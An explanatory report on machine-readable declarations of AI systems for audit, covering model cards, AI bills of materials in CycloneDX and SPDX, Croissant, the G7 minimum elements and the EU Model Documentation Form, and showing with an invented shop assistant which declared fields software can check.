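# Machine-readable declarations of AI systems for audit

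## What a declaration states and what an auditor asks of it

A machine-readable declaration of an AI system is a structured file in which a developer or operator states what the system consists of, how much computation went into training it, how it scored on tests, and where and with what permissions it runs. Developers already publish much of this in prose reports, but someone has to read a sentence such as "we trained the model on roughly fifteen trillion tokens of mostly public text" to get the number out (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text). In a declaration, the number sits in a field with a fixed name and type, so an auditor's software can extract it from a thousand files, sort the files by it, and flag any in which it has changed since last month.

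The schema is the set of rules that fix the names and types of the fields. It specifies whether the author must fill in each field and what the field may contain: a number, a date, a list, one of several set options, or free text, which allows any wording. Software can store free text but cannot compare or test it, so it can do little more with a file that is mostly free text than with an ordinary report.

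### From model cards to bills of materials

Documentation of machine learning models began as prose. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- to two-page record. They suggested nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats, and wanted test results broken down by group. Their sample card described a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall average would have hidden.

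Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, applied the idea to training data, borrowing from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet. Their datasheet is a questionnaire. They worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers, and they did not want the work automated, because they hoped that answering by hand would make dataset creators reflect. They also said that a datasheet neither replaces a schema nor proves what a dataset contains. Audit software, by contrast, needs short answers in a fixed form that someone can test.

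Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators. They doubted that standardisation could prevent misleading results, at least in the near term, and recommended third-party audits alongside the cards. Both formats caught on anyway. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the paper introducing each format has more than 2,000 citations and that model cards have been adopted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

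The practice of making declarations machine-readable comes from software security. Modern programs contain a lot of other people's code, so when a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used library, every organisation has to work out which of its programs include that library. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components that lets software do this search. A US executive order of May 2021 required the Department of Commerce to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so. *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (NTIA, 2021) lists seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the data and timestamp. Most of these fields identify a component so that software can look it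 up in a database of known flaws, and none records how well the component works.

In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that AI is software and that models and their data therefore belong in the software bill of materials (SBOM), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI SBOM, which adds models and datasets to the ordinary components. One element, the model description, covers capabilities, known limitations and lineage, which is roughly the content of a model card. Software can look up a version number in an AI SBOM, but a person still has to read and judge the account of "known weaknesses" in the same file.

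### An example system and its declaration

Consider an invented case. A developer trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. An online shop licenses the model, runs it on rented servers and builds a customer-support assistant on it. The shop then issues a declaration for the assistant, which in shortened form looks like this:

| Field | Entry | What the schema accepts |
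|---|---|---|
| Weights hash | 9f2c…e41b | 64 hexadecimal characters |
| Parameter count | 70,000,000,000 | a whole number |
| Datasets | web crawl, licensed books, public code; 15 trillion tokens in all | a list of names and a token count |
| Training FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | a positive number |
| Benchmark score | MMLU, 0.80 | a test name and a number from 0 to 1 |
| Endpoint | address of the shop's chat service | a web address |
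| Tools allowed | order lookup, help-page search | a list of names |
| Safety statement | "The assistant is safe for customer use." | any text |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and a model's training compute is the total of all the FLOPs used to produce it. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. The endpoint is the address that other software uses to reach the service.

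The top five rows concern the model and the bottom three the system around it. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. This model has 70 billion of them, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model consists of those weights and the architecture, the sequence of calculations that turns text into a prediction of the next token. It cannot look up an order on its own. An AI system is one or more models together with the prompts, tools, filters and software that make them usable. The shop's system combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), a filter for abusive messages and the two tools in the table.

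Deployment means running the system for real users, and the deployment configuration is the settings the model runs under: version, numerical precision, system prompt, tools, filters, permissions and network access. The operator can change most of these within hours without changing the model's weights.

One model can therefore be part of many systems. The developer may also license the same weights to a hospital that uses them to summarise letters, and to a software firm that gives the model a command line and lets it run programs. The three declarations would match in their top five rows and in little else, and an auditor could learn almost nothing about the software firm's system from evidence that the shop's assistant is harmless. Gebru and colleagues made the same point about electronic components, which end up in systems whose behaviour may be far removed from the components' own roles.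 The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accordingly lists nine elements for the system as a whole and, separately, thirteen for the models inside it. A system may contain several models, since it can combine a language model with classifiers or agents.

### Four questions about one file

An auditor who receives the shop's file has to check whether it is well-formed, whether the shop issued it, whether its statements are true, and whether anything is missing. Each check needs different evidence, and passing one doesn't show that the file will pass another.

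A schema validator, a program that compares a file with its schema, checks whether the file is well-formed, not whether its values are accurate. For the training FLOP, it confirms that the field exists and holds a positive number. If the shop had entered 6.3 × 10²³, a tenth of the real figure, the file would still pass. The file would fail if the shop had written "about 6.3 septillion", which is true, because the schema accepts only a number there.

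Further checks can close part of this gap. According to the documentation of JSON Schema, a widely used language for writing schemas, a schema cannot express certain relationships between data elements because it contains no arbitrary code. Complex formats are therefore likely to need a second, semantic round of checks in an ordinary programming language. Such a check could use a common rule of thumb, about six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ and exposes the false entry. But whoever writes the file could defeat this check by also cutting the token count to 1.5 trillion, which would make the entries consistent even though two of them were false. CycloneDX, one of the two widely used formats for bills of materials, relies on schemas alone for validation, according to Ecma International, the body that adopted it as a standard. A "valid" CycloneDX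 file is therefore only guaranteed to be well-formed.

An auditor also asks whether the shop issued the file, since a reseller could raise the benchmark score from 0.80 to 0.90 before passing the declaration on. A digital signature guards against this. The shop's software computes a hash of the declaration and combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the shop holds, to produce the signature. The auditor's software checks the signature against the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the declaration has changed. The auditor also needs some assurance, usually from a third party, that the public key belongs to the shop. NTIA encouraged signing in 2021, and the successor document, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), made the author's signature one of the minimum elements.

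A score that was wrong from the start will still verify. CISA also distinguishes the author of a bill of materials from the producer of a component, and that distinction matters here because the shop copied its MMLU score from the developer without running the test. The shop's signature shows that it repeated the number, but leaves open whether the developer ever measured it. For that, the auditor would want a declaration signed by the developer, which the shop's file could link to.

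An auditor needs evidence from outside the file to check whether a declaration is true, and the weights hash is about the easiest entry to check. The auditor obtains the weights and computes their hash, which takes minutes. If it matches the declared value, the auditor has the same files that the shop declared. Getting the weights is harder, because a developer may guard them as its most valuable secret. If the shop had rented access to the model over the internet, it would not have the files either, and under CISA's guidance an author in that position should enter the hash as unknown. A match also doesn't show whether the endpoint is currently running those files.

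Other rows are harder to check. An auditor with the weights can count the parameters, but has to rerun the exam to check the score and needs records of the training run to check the FLOP count. It is unclear what would count as evidence for the safety statement, because "safe for customer use" does not specify a test that the assistant could fail.

A declaration can still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the assistant can also issue refunds, but the shop left that tool off the list. The file is well-formed, the signature verifies, and both listed tools exist and work as described. Yet the auditor doesn't learn that the assistant can issue refunds, which is the only one of its powers that could cost the shop a significant amount of money.

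Software security has faced this problem for years, because much of the use of an inventory is in showing what a product does not contain. CISA wants the recipient of a bill of materials to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the affected component is not on the list. NTIA called this the ability to "prove the negative" and noted that it requires a complete or nearly complete inventory. It said readers should presume that the list of a component's dependencies is incomplete unless the author affirmatively states otherwise. CISA now also asks authors to mark each absent value as either unknown to them or withheld, and CycloneDX has a field for declaring a list complete, incomplete or unknown. These rules help, mainly because they replace an unexplained omission with a statement for which the organization is accountable, but a list declared complete may still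 be incomplete.

An auditor has to examine the system itself to catch a false declaration. For ordinary software, CISA suggests binary analysis, in which tools inspect the finished program for components missing from the list, though it places accuracy and completeness outside the scope of its minimum elements. For the shop's assistant, the nearest equivalent would be to compare the tool list with the server's settings and logs. A missing dataset is harder to find because a weights file doesn't list the texts used to train the model. The shop may also run a second assistant that it never declared, and checking every row of the first assistant's declaration might not reveal it.

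## Formats for listing models, data and software

A declaration can use an existing format. CycloneDX and SPDX began as formats for listing the components of ordinary software, and their maintainers have since added fields for models and datasets. A third format, Croissant, describes only datasets. The G7's minimum elements for an AI SBOM specify what a file should contain but not its format, so anyone who follows them still needs a format such as CycloneDX or SPDX.

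The AI fields add to the general inventory that CISA revised in July 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026), the revision added ten data fields, including a hash of each component, the algorithm that produced the hash, the component's licence and the stage of development at which the author generated the inventory. In 2021 an author could list only the components a program uses directly, but the inventory now has to include the components of those components as well, with no limit on depth. The shop would have to list the chat server, the library that runs the model and every smaller library they depend on.

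CISA added no fields specific to AI. According to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026), CISA recognised that a normal SBOM leaves out model cards and data cards, but referred readers to the G7 list for those. Cloud services like the shop's assistant are also difficult to inventory, because one company may build the service and another run it, and the software changes constantly. A new inventory for every change could create too much paperwork for both companies, so CISA suggests automated snapshots.

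### The example model in CycloneDX

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, maintains CycloneDX, which has covered machine learning models since version 1.5. The current edition of Ecma International's standard, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), defines version 1.7. Files use JSON, a text format in which each value follows its name and braces group related values. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) contains worked examples, mostly for Qwen-7B, an open language model from Alibaba Cloud.

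Suppose that the developer of the invented model keeps the original weights at 32-bit precision and licenses a 16-bit copy to the shop. In CycloneDX, a short entry for that copy could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-70b",
      "version": "1.2",
      "purl": "pkg:generic/example-lab/example-70b@1.2",
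      "hashes": [
        { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c…e41b" }
      ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          { "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "example-70b-fp32",
            "version": "1.2" }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [
            { "type": "dataset", "name": "web crawl" },
            { "type": "dataset", "name": "licensed books",
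              "classification": "private" },
            { "type": "dataset", "name": "public code" }
          ]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the format and its version so a validator can apply the right schema. The `type` line marks the component as a model. OWASP recommends a model card for every component of this type and forbids one for any other type, a rule that software can enforce.

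The developer chooses the `name` and `version`. Many models don't have version numbers like those of software, so for models on Hugging Face, the guide uses the commit hash, which identifies one saved state of a repository.

The `purl` line holds a package URL, a standard identifier that combines a package's source, name and version. The guide's package URL for Qwen-7B starts with `pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@` and ends with the commit hash. A package URL can also identify a single file. For example, a repository for the related model Qwen3-8B contains four files with the same model at different numerical precisions, and each file can have its own package URL. The invented developer distributes its model privately, so its package URL has the type `generic` and does not lead to a public page.

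The `hashes` field holds the fingerprint of the weights file. The guide's model examples show commit hashes instead, which identify the version of a repository, but an auditor can't recompute them from a weights file alone. Large models usually come in several files, and each needs its own component entry and hash. Even Qwen-7B, a tenth of the size of the example model, comes in eight files.

The `pedigree` entry names the parent model. Converting the weights from 32 to 16 bits changes the file and therefore its hash, even though the two copies should behave almost identically. An auditor cannot tell from the hashes that one file came from the other, so the auditor depends on the developer to state it in this entry. OWASP asks for the same kind of entry when a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller dataset), prunes it (removes less important weights) or adds adapters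 (small trainable layers attached to an otherwise unchanged model).

The `datasets` list can describe each dataset in place, as here, or refer to a separate component. OWASP prefers separate components for most security and compliance work because they can record a dataset's origin, history and attestations. Describing a dataset in place suits private data, such as the licensed books. The guide shows no field for the number of tokens, so the developer would have to record the figure of 15 trillion in a custom property, a name-value pair that the developer defines.

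### Fields that software can test

An auditor's software can do more with identifiers, hashes, licences and dependency graphs than with other fields. For an identifier, it can check the format of the package URL and look up the package if it is public. It could confirm that the Qwen-7B repository exists and contains the stated commit, but for the private example model it could only check that the name and version in the URL match those in the lines above it.

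The guide's clearest example of a testable hash is for training software. In a sample description of a training setup, OWASP lists a container image (a bundle of programs packaged to run together) from the chip maker Nvidia, with its full 64-character SHA-256 hash. Anyone who obtains the image can recompute the hash, but this doesn't show whether the developer used the image for training.

SPDX has the most explicit rule for licences. To conform to its *AI* profile, a file must give each AI package exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence. The declared licence is the one the package's producer states, and the concluded licence is the one the file's creator considers correct after examining the package. Software can check that each package has one of each and flag every package where the two differ, but it can't establish whether the developer had the right to license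 the model, which may depend on contracts for the training data.

A dependency graph records which components need which others. In the guide's sample graph, the Nvidia container depends on an H100 chip and provides several libraries, including NCCL, which chips use to exchange data during training. Software can check that every name in such a graph matches a listed component and that the details of each component agree. In this example, it would find that the graph refers to "cuda-toolkit" while the component list has that library under a longer identifier, and that the entry for NCCL gives version 2.19.3 in one line and 2.29.2 in its package URL. These mismatches do little harm in a tutorial, but in a real declaration the conflicting version numbers could make a search for programs with a flawed version of NCCL return different results depending on which line it read.

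Fields with a fixed set of options are easy to compare, but people can still choose the wrong option. CycloneDX offers five options for the general approach to training: supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning. OWASP's guide lists Qwen-7B as "supervised", but its glossary describes large language models as products of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict parts of unlabelled data from other parts. The guide also lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback for the same model, and a single option can't describe that sequence. The entry still passes validation, so if a regulator sorted models by this field, the groups would partly reflect how the people filling it in had interpreted it.

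Custom properties are even less reliable. OWASP CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* reserves standard names for common properties, such as `cdx:ai-ml:model:language` for a model's languages. The guide specifies `languages` instead. A schema validator accepts both names, but a search for one misses the files that use the other. For the parameter count, the taxonomy recommends a number with a letter, so the example model's 70,000,000,000 parameters become "70B". Software has to convert that text back into a number before it can compare models, and it cannot distinguish 70.0 billion parameters from 70.4 billion.

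### Limitations, ethics and intended use

The rest of a CycloneDX model card is largely free text. Its "considerations" cover intended users, use cases, technical limitations, performance trade-offs, ethical considerations and fairness assessments. Some of these have separate fields, but each field accepts any wording. An ethical consideration has a name and a mitigation strategy, and a fairness assessment can include a group at risk, the harms to it and a way to reduce them. OWASP acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for ethical considerations and recommends putting further description into the name field.

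The sample entries for Qwen-7B include a use case for chatbots that handle simple questions and escalate difficult ones. They list users talking the model out of its safety rules as an ethical consideration, with filtering of inputs and outputs as the suggested mitigation. One listed limitation is that the model may repeat itself when it always picks the most probable next token. An auditor could test this by running the model in that setting and counting the repetitions, but the entry gives no rate to compare the count with, so almost any result would be consistent with it.

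The guide also gives inconsistent figures for Qwen-7B's context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The structured property lists 8,192 tokens, while the free-text limitations list 32,768, extendable to 131,072 with a special technique. The mismatch is probably because OWASP presents the limitations as a sample of what might apply to a typical model of this size. Real authors are likely to use generic text too when they fill in a long form, and it can stay in a file long after it has stopped fitting the model.

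An auditor could give the free text to a language model, which might well notice that 8,192 and 32,768 conflict. This would make free text easier to read, but many entries would still be impossible to test. The sample statement that Qwen-7B "may still reflect societal biases" is compatible with every test result and true of practically every language model. Even with a model's help, the auditor needs a named test, a group of people and a threshold to test for bias.

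### How SPDX gained its AI and Dataset profiles

SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a format from the Linux Foundation, and an earlier version has been an ISO standard since 2021. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, consists of profiles, which are sets of fields for particular purposes such as licensing or security. Two of them cover AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2026) describes how a working group wrote these two profiles and then tested whether they covered what users need.

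The group started in 2021 and held weekly online meetings that anyone could join. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, of whom 20 attended more than six. Members drew up 103 candidate fields from their own experience and from existing documents such as model cards and datasheets. They kept a field only if it served the purpose of the inventory, had a workable representation and had consensus support. Rajbahadur and colleagues report 36 final fields, with 20 in the AI profile and 18 in the Dataset profile. The profiles add up to 38, so the total presumably counts shared fields only once. Authors must fill in five fields for a model and six for a dataset.

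The group kept the required part small because practitioners had objected to early drafts that tried to capture everything, saying that most organisations don't keep such detailed records. It gave up on listing every possible form of bias, for example, and created one field for known biases. Public comments led to more structure in some fields. At a conference in 2023, someone asked whether software could query the entries for energy consumption and metrics, which were then free text, and the group replaced them with structured types.

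The minimal example on the SPDX AI Working Group's website describes an invented program that classifies the sentiment of texts. It records the energy used for inference as 0.0000036 kilowatt-hours, with the quantity and unit in separate fields, so software can add up or compare such entries. Metrics have less structure. Each consists of a name chosen by the author and a value, such as "f1" and "0.4669192".

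Rajbahadur and colleagues checked the finished specification in four ways:

- They compared it with regulations and ethical standards. The fields could hold 13 of the 14 kinds of information that two articles of the EU AI Act require for registration. The missing one was a way to state which parties took part in testing.
- They extracted 46 requirements from eight earlier studies, grouped under use cases that a CISA-convened team had published, and found a place for every one.
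- They interviewed ten practitioners from outside the group between 2022 and mid-2023, without showing them the proposed fields, and asked what an inventory should contain. The specification covered everything they named except configuration and deployment, which the group postponed to version 3.1.
- In 2024, a team at a large multinational software company compared the fields with the company's internal checklists. The fields covered all the requirements for developers, and the team could fill 40% of the fields for outside models automatically.

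These results are good evidence that SPDX can record most of what regulators and engineers ask for, but weaker evidence that software can use the entries. Rajbahadur and colleagues concede that the good match with medical-device rules comes partly from free-text fields for summaries and descriptions, which may limit automation. A requirement counts as covered if some field can hold the answer, and a comment field can hold almost any answer. None of the four checks measured whether two people describing the same model would fill in the fields the same way, or whether the entries would be true.

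SPDX 3.0 can describe the shop's language model in detail, but the group postponed the configuration and deployment fields that interviewees requested. The shop needs those fields for the bottom half of its declaration, including the tools and the endpoint. For version 3.1, the group is working on fields for agents, fine-tuning history and links between datasets and prompts.

### Croissant and the description of datasets

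The Dataset profile in SPDX records a dataset's origin, size and intended use, how it was collected and processed, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Croissant has the narrower, practical aim of letting machine learning software load a dataset without custom code. MLCommons, an industry consortium, published it in 2024. The format builds on the vocabulary websites use to describe their contents to search engines.

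A Croissant file has four layers. The first gives general information such as name, licence and creator. The second lists the data files with their addresses, formats and hashes. The third describes the structure of the records, such as which column contains the text. The fourth adds information for training programs, such as which records to use for training and which to hold back for testing. For the "public code" in the example, the Croissant file might list a thousand archives with a hash for each, and describe every record as having a program, a programming language and a licence.

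Croissant's structural fields have an advantage over most fields in a bill of materials, because using the dataset tests them. If the author gives a wrong address or misnames a column, the loading program fails and users report the error. An error in the account of how the data was collected doesn't stop the dataset from loading, so this test doesn't catch it. Outsiders also can't test the fields for the licensed books this way, because they can't load them. Rajbahadur and colleagues criticise Croissant and similar formats for isolating the AI details from the rest of the software, and want SPDX to connect to Croissant.

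### The seven clusters of the G7 list

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts its 50 minimum elements into seven clusters. The last column shows what the shop might enter.

| Cluster | Elements | What the author records | Possible entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | author, signature, tool and date of the inventory itself | signed by the shop |
| System level properties | 9 | components, data flow, use of data, area of application | customer support; model, filter and two tools |
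| Models | 13 | identifier, hash, producer, training methods, licence | hash 9f2c…e41b |
| Datasets | 10 | origin, hash, statistics, sensitivity, licence | books under copyright |
| Infrastructure | 2 | software needed to run the system; link to a hardware inventory | library that runs the model |
| Security properties | 4 | protective measures, certificates, sources on known flaws | filter for abusive messages |
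| Key performance indicators | 2 | security test results; uptime, speed and similar figures | 99.9% uptime |

The list covers more of the running system than the SPDX 3.0 profiles do. Its data-flow element, for example, includes input and output endpoints, outside services and the protocols agents use to communicate with each other. The shop could use it to show that customer messages pass through the filter, then the model, and sometimes on to the order database.

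A link can satisfy many elements. The examples for training methods link to documentation about the type of learning and the later stages of training, and those for data usage link to technical documents. Software can check that a link works and flag changes to the linked page, but someone has to read the page to learn whether the shop uses customers' conversations to improve the model.

The hashes, identifiers and signatures are much closer to being testable by software. The Group recommends connecting the inventory to vulnerability scanners and security advisories, because an AI SBOM alone is not enough to make the supply chain more secure.

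### No standard place for training compute

None of the 50 elements covers the amount of computation used in training. The model properties include the parameter count, and the examples for the datasets' statistical properties include averages and ranges, but the list doesn't include the number of training tokens. An auditor who had only the minimum elements for the example model would know that it has 70 billion parameters but couldn't apply the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The hardware element doesn't help, since it covers the machines on which the system is deployed. The omission makes sense for a document about cybersecurity, because training compute, unlike a component's version, can't be used to identify a known flaw.

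CycloneDX has no standard field for training compute either. The names reserved for AI properties cover the parameter count, tuning methods and settings such as the number of layers, but not training FLOP. A developer can use a catch-all name to add `cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:_undefined:training_flop` with the value "6.3e24". Another developer might call the same quantity `compute` and give it as 72,900 petaFLOP/s-days, a unit equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Both files would be valid, but software that looked for the first name would find nothing in the second file. The SPDX fields that Rajbahadur and colleagues list for training include one for energy and a general one for information about training, but none for FLOP.

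CycloneDX records energy in much more detail. Authors can enter kilowatt-hours for each activity, such as data preparation, training, fine-tuning and inference, along with the energy source and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions. OWASP designed these fields with the EU AI Act's disclosure rules in mind.

Energy is a poor substitute for a FLOP count. If the developer declares 5 million kilowatt-hours for training, a rate of 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour gives the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the example, but older chips that achieve half that rate give only 3.15 × 10²⁴. The auditor would therefore need to know the type of chip and how fully the developer used it. Energy entries can also be badly wrong and still pass validation. In an example that OWASP labels as fake, training uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours and emits 31.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A gas-fired power station emits roughly half a kilogram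 per kilowatt-hour, so the emissions figure is more than a hundred thousand times too high for that much energy.

### The autonomy element that the G7 left out

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an element for a system's level of decision-making or autonomy. It recognised that this could help people judge the impact of a damaging compromise and might become more relevant as agents develop. But it decided against a separate element because jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

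That is a reasonable explanation for a list that seven countries and the EU had to agree on, but it leaves auditors to work out the answer from other entries. An attacker who takes over the shop's assistant can read orders, while one who takes over the software firm's system, which runs the same model with a command line, can execute programs. The G7 file would show this difference only if whoever wrote it listed the tools among the system components or in the data flow, and clearly described what each one allows.

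SPDX 3.0 has a field, `autonomyType`, that records whether a system can decide or act without human involvement. It accepts "yes", "no" or "no assertion". Software can easily search for the answer, but the answer does little to distinguish one system from another. The shop's assistant replies to customers without a person in between, and the firm's system runs programs without one, so both operators could truthfully enter "yes". A more useful field would record what the system may do and which actions need a person's approval.

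### CycloneDX 2.0 and the basis of a claim

OWASP CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expects Ecma to approve it in December. In late August, Ecma still listed the edition for version 1.7 as the current standard. Existing files will continue to work. The additions in version 2.0 include records of what an agent may do and what it has been observed doing.

The most important change for auditors may be that CycloneDX 2.0 is to require every determination to include the technique and tool behind it, the degree of confidence, the location of the evidence, the time and the party making the claim. Version 1.7 had already improved the record of where information in a file came from. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v1.7 released* explains that users can trace each tool's contribution and each later addition.

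Today, when someone discovers a flaw in the library that runs the shop's model, the library's supplier can often just declare its product "not affected", and customers have to take its word for it. Under the new rule, the supplier would also have to state that it reached this conclusion by scanning a list of components, and how confident it is. An independent tester who had broken into the same product could add the opposite conclusion to the same file, with the working attack as evidence. The auditor would see who made each claim and could give more weight to the demonstrated attack.

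The party making a claim also chooses the confidence figure, so a supplier can enter a high one to reassure customers. Two suppliers may also mean different things by 90% unless someone later compares their claims with the facts. The technique and the location of the evidence are harder to misrepresent, because the auditor can ask for the scan or the log and repeat the analysis. If the shop had to give the same details for "The assistant is safe for customer use", it would have to name a test or leave the technique field blank, and software can find blank fields across many files.

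## What laws require and what developers publish

Even if a format has a field for every fact about a model, developers can leave most of the fields blank. They fill them in when a law, a customer or public pressure gives them a reason to.

The EU's AI Act sets out in detail what providers must record about general-purpose AI models, which other companies can build into many kinds of product. Annex XI lists what providers must document for regulators, and Annex XII lists what they must tell the companies that build on their models.

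### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the work on its Transparency Chapter, which combines the parts of the two annexes that apply to every provider into a single *Model Documentation Form*.

A company that signs the code promises to record all the information listed on the form, though it may use its own layout. It also has to update the record when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they meet certain conditions, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

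The form has eight sections: general information, model properties, distribution and licences, use, the training process, data, computing resources and energy. It has no field for test results, so the example model's MMLU score of 0.80 could not be recorded on it. The Act requires test results only for models with systemic risk, whose providers put them in separate documentation.

Marks beside each item show who may receive it. The AI Office is the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise AI systems in each member state. The shop in the example is a downstream provider, because it builds a system on someone else's model. The developer's entries could look like this:

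| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training data | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | not included |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | not included |
| Training time | number of days, and days per type of chip | 1 to 3 months | not included |
| Training energy | 5,000 megawatt-hours | 5,000 megawatt-hours | not included |
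| Hash or service address | included | included | not included |
| Types of data source | ticked boxes | ticked boxes | ticked boxes |
| Hardware and software needed to run it | not included | not included | short description |

The figures for national authorities may be too coarse to check against each other. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so an authority could estimate a model's parameter count by dividing its training compute by six times its training tokens. With 10²⁴ FLOP and 2 × 10¹³ tokens, it would get about 8 billion parameters, far below the declared range of 50 to 100 billion, and the developer's rounding would look like a false statement.

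The instruction to record compute "up to its order of magnitude" can also be read in two ways. One developer might drop the 6.3 and write 10²⁴, while another might round to the nearest power of ten and write 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. With 10²⁵, the rule gives 83 billion parameters and the entries agree. A schema could remove the ambiguity by specifying the rounding method.

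The shop doesn't get the token count, the training compute or the hash, although it holds a copy of the weights and could check them against the hash within minutes. The shop can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act, and a signatory normally has to answer within 14 days. It's unclear whether a hash would count as such information, so the shop would do better to ask for one in its licence contract.

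### A document to fill in

The fillable version of the form is a Word file with text boxes and tick boxes. Some entries come close to what a schema would specify. For example, energy has to be given in megawatt-hours and compute in floating-point operations, both to at least two significant figures for the AI Office. Software could extract these values fairly reliably if every company kept the layout.

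Much of the rest is prose. Fifteen items have recommended lengths, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process, for a total of about 3,000 words. Even the size of the training data needs careful interpretation, because the developer chooses the unit and may count documents instead of tokens.

Regulators also receive information from the completed forms only on request. The AI Office has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its tasks at that time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. A regulator that wanted to rank every model on the European market by training compute would probably have to justify a request to each provider and then copy the answers out of separate documents.

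The public receives even less. Signatories must publish contact details for requests, and the code encourages them to consider publishing the documentation. The Act separately requires a public summary of the content used for training.

### The database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also calls for an EU database where providers register high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's customer-support assistant would not be in it. Most of the database will be public, and the Act requires the public part to be machine-readable.

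Many of the entries will still be written descriptions. Providers have to name themselves and their system, list the member states where it is available, and describe its intended purpose, the data it uses and its operating logic. Software could find every system available in Portugal, but someone would have to read the descriptions to find those that rank job applicants by video interview.

The database will take longer to fill than the EU first planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

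### US state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. For each new frontier model, they must also publish its release date, languages and intended uses, and summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The example model would fall outside the law because its training compute is about a sixteenth of the threshold.

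New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state prescribes a schema, so a developer can comply with a web page or a PDF. An auditor can use these documents to hold a company to its promises, but would struggle to use software to compare two companies' documents, because each company chooses its own wording and format.

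Other measures concern the auditors who would read a declaration. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, called for a state register of AI auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, but an external auditor with access to a company's internal records could compare them with the declarations it publishes.

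### What large developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an index begun in 2023, scores large developers on their openness. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators the company meets. A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the basis for many products. One indicator is whether the company discloses the compute used in the final training run, and another is whether it discloses the default system prompt for at least one way of using the model.

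The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. The average score was about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, so two of the main rows in the example declaration have no public source for many leading models.

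In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself. They may still have disclosed some of it, because a company earns credit for basic properties only if it discloses all of the inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. A company that omits only the parameter count scores the same on that indicator as one that discloses none of these.

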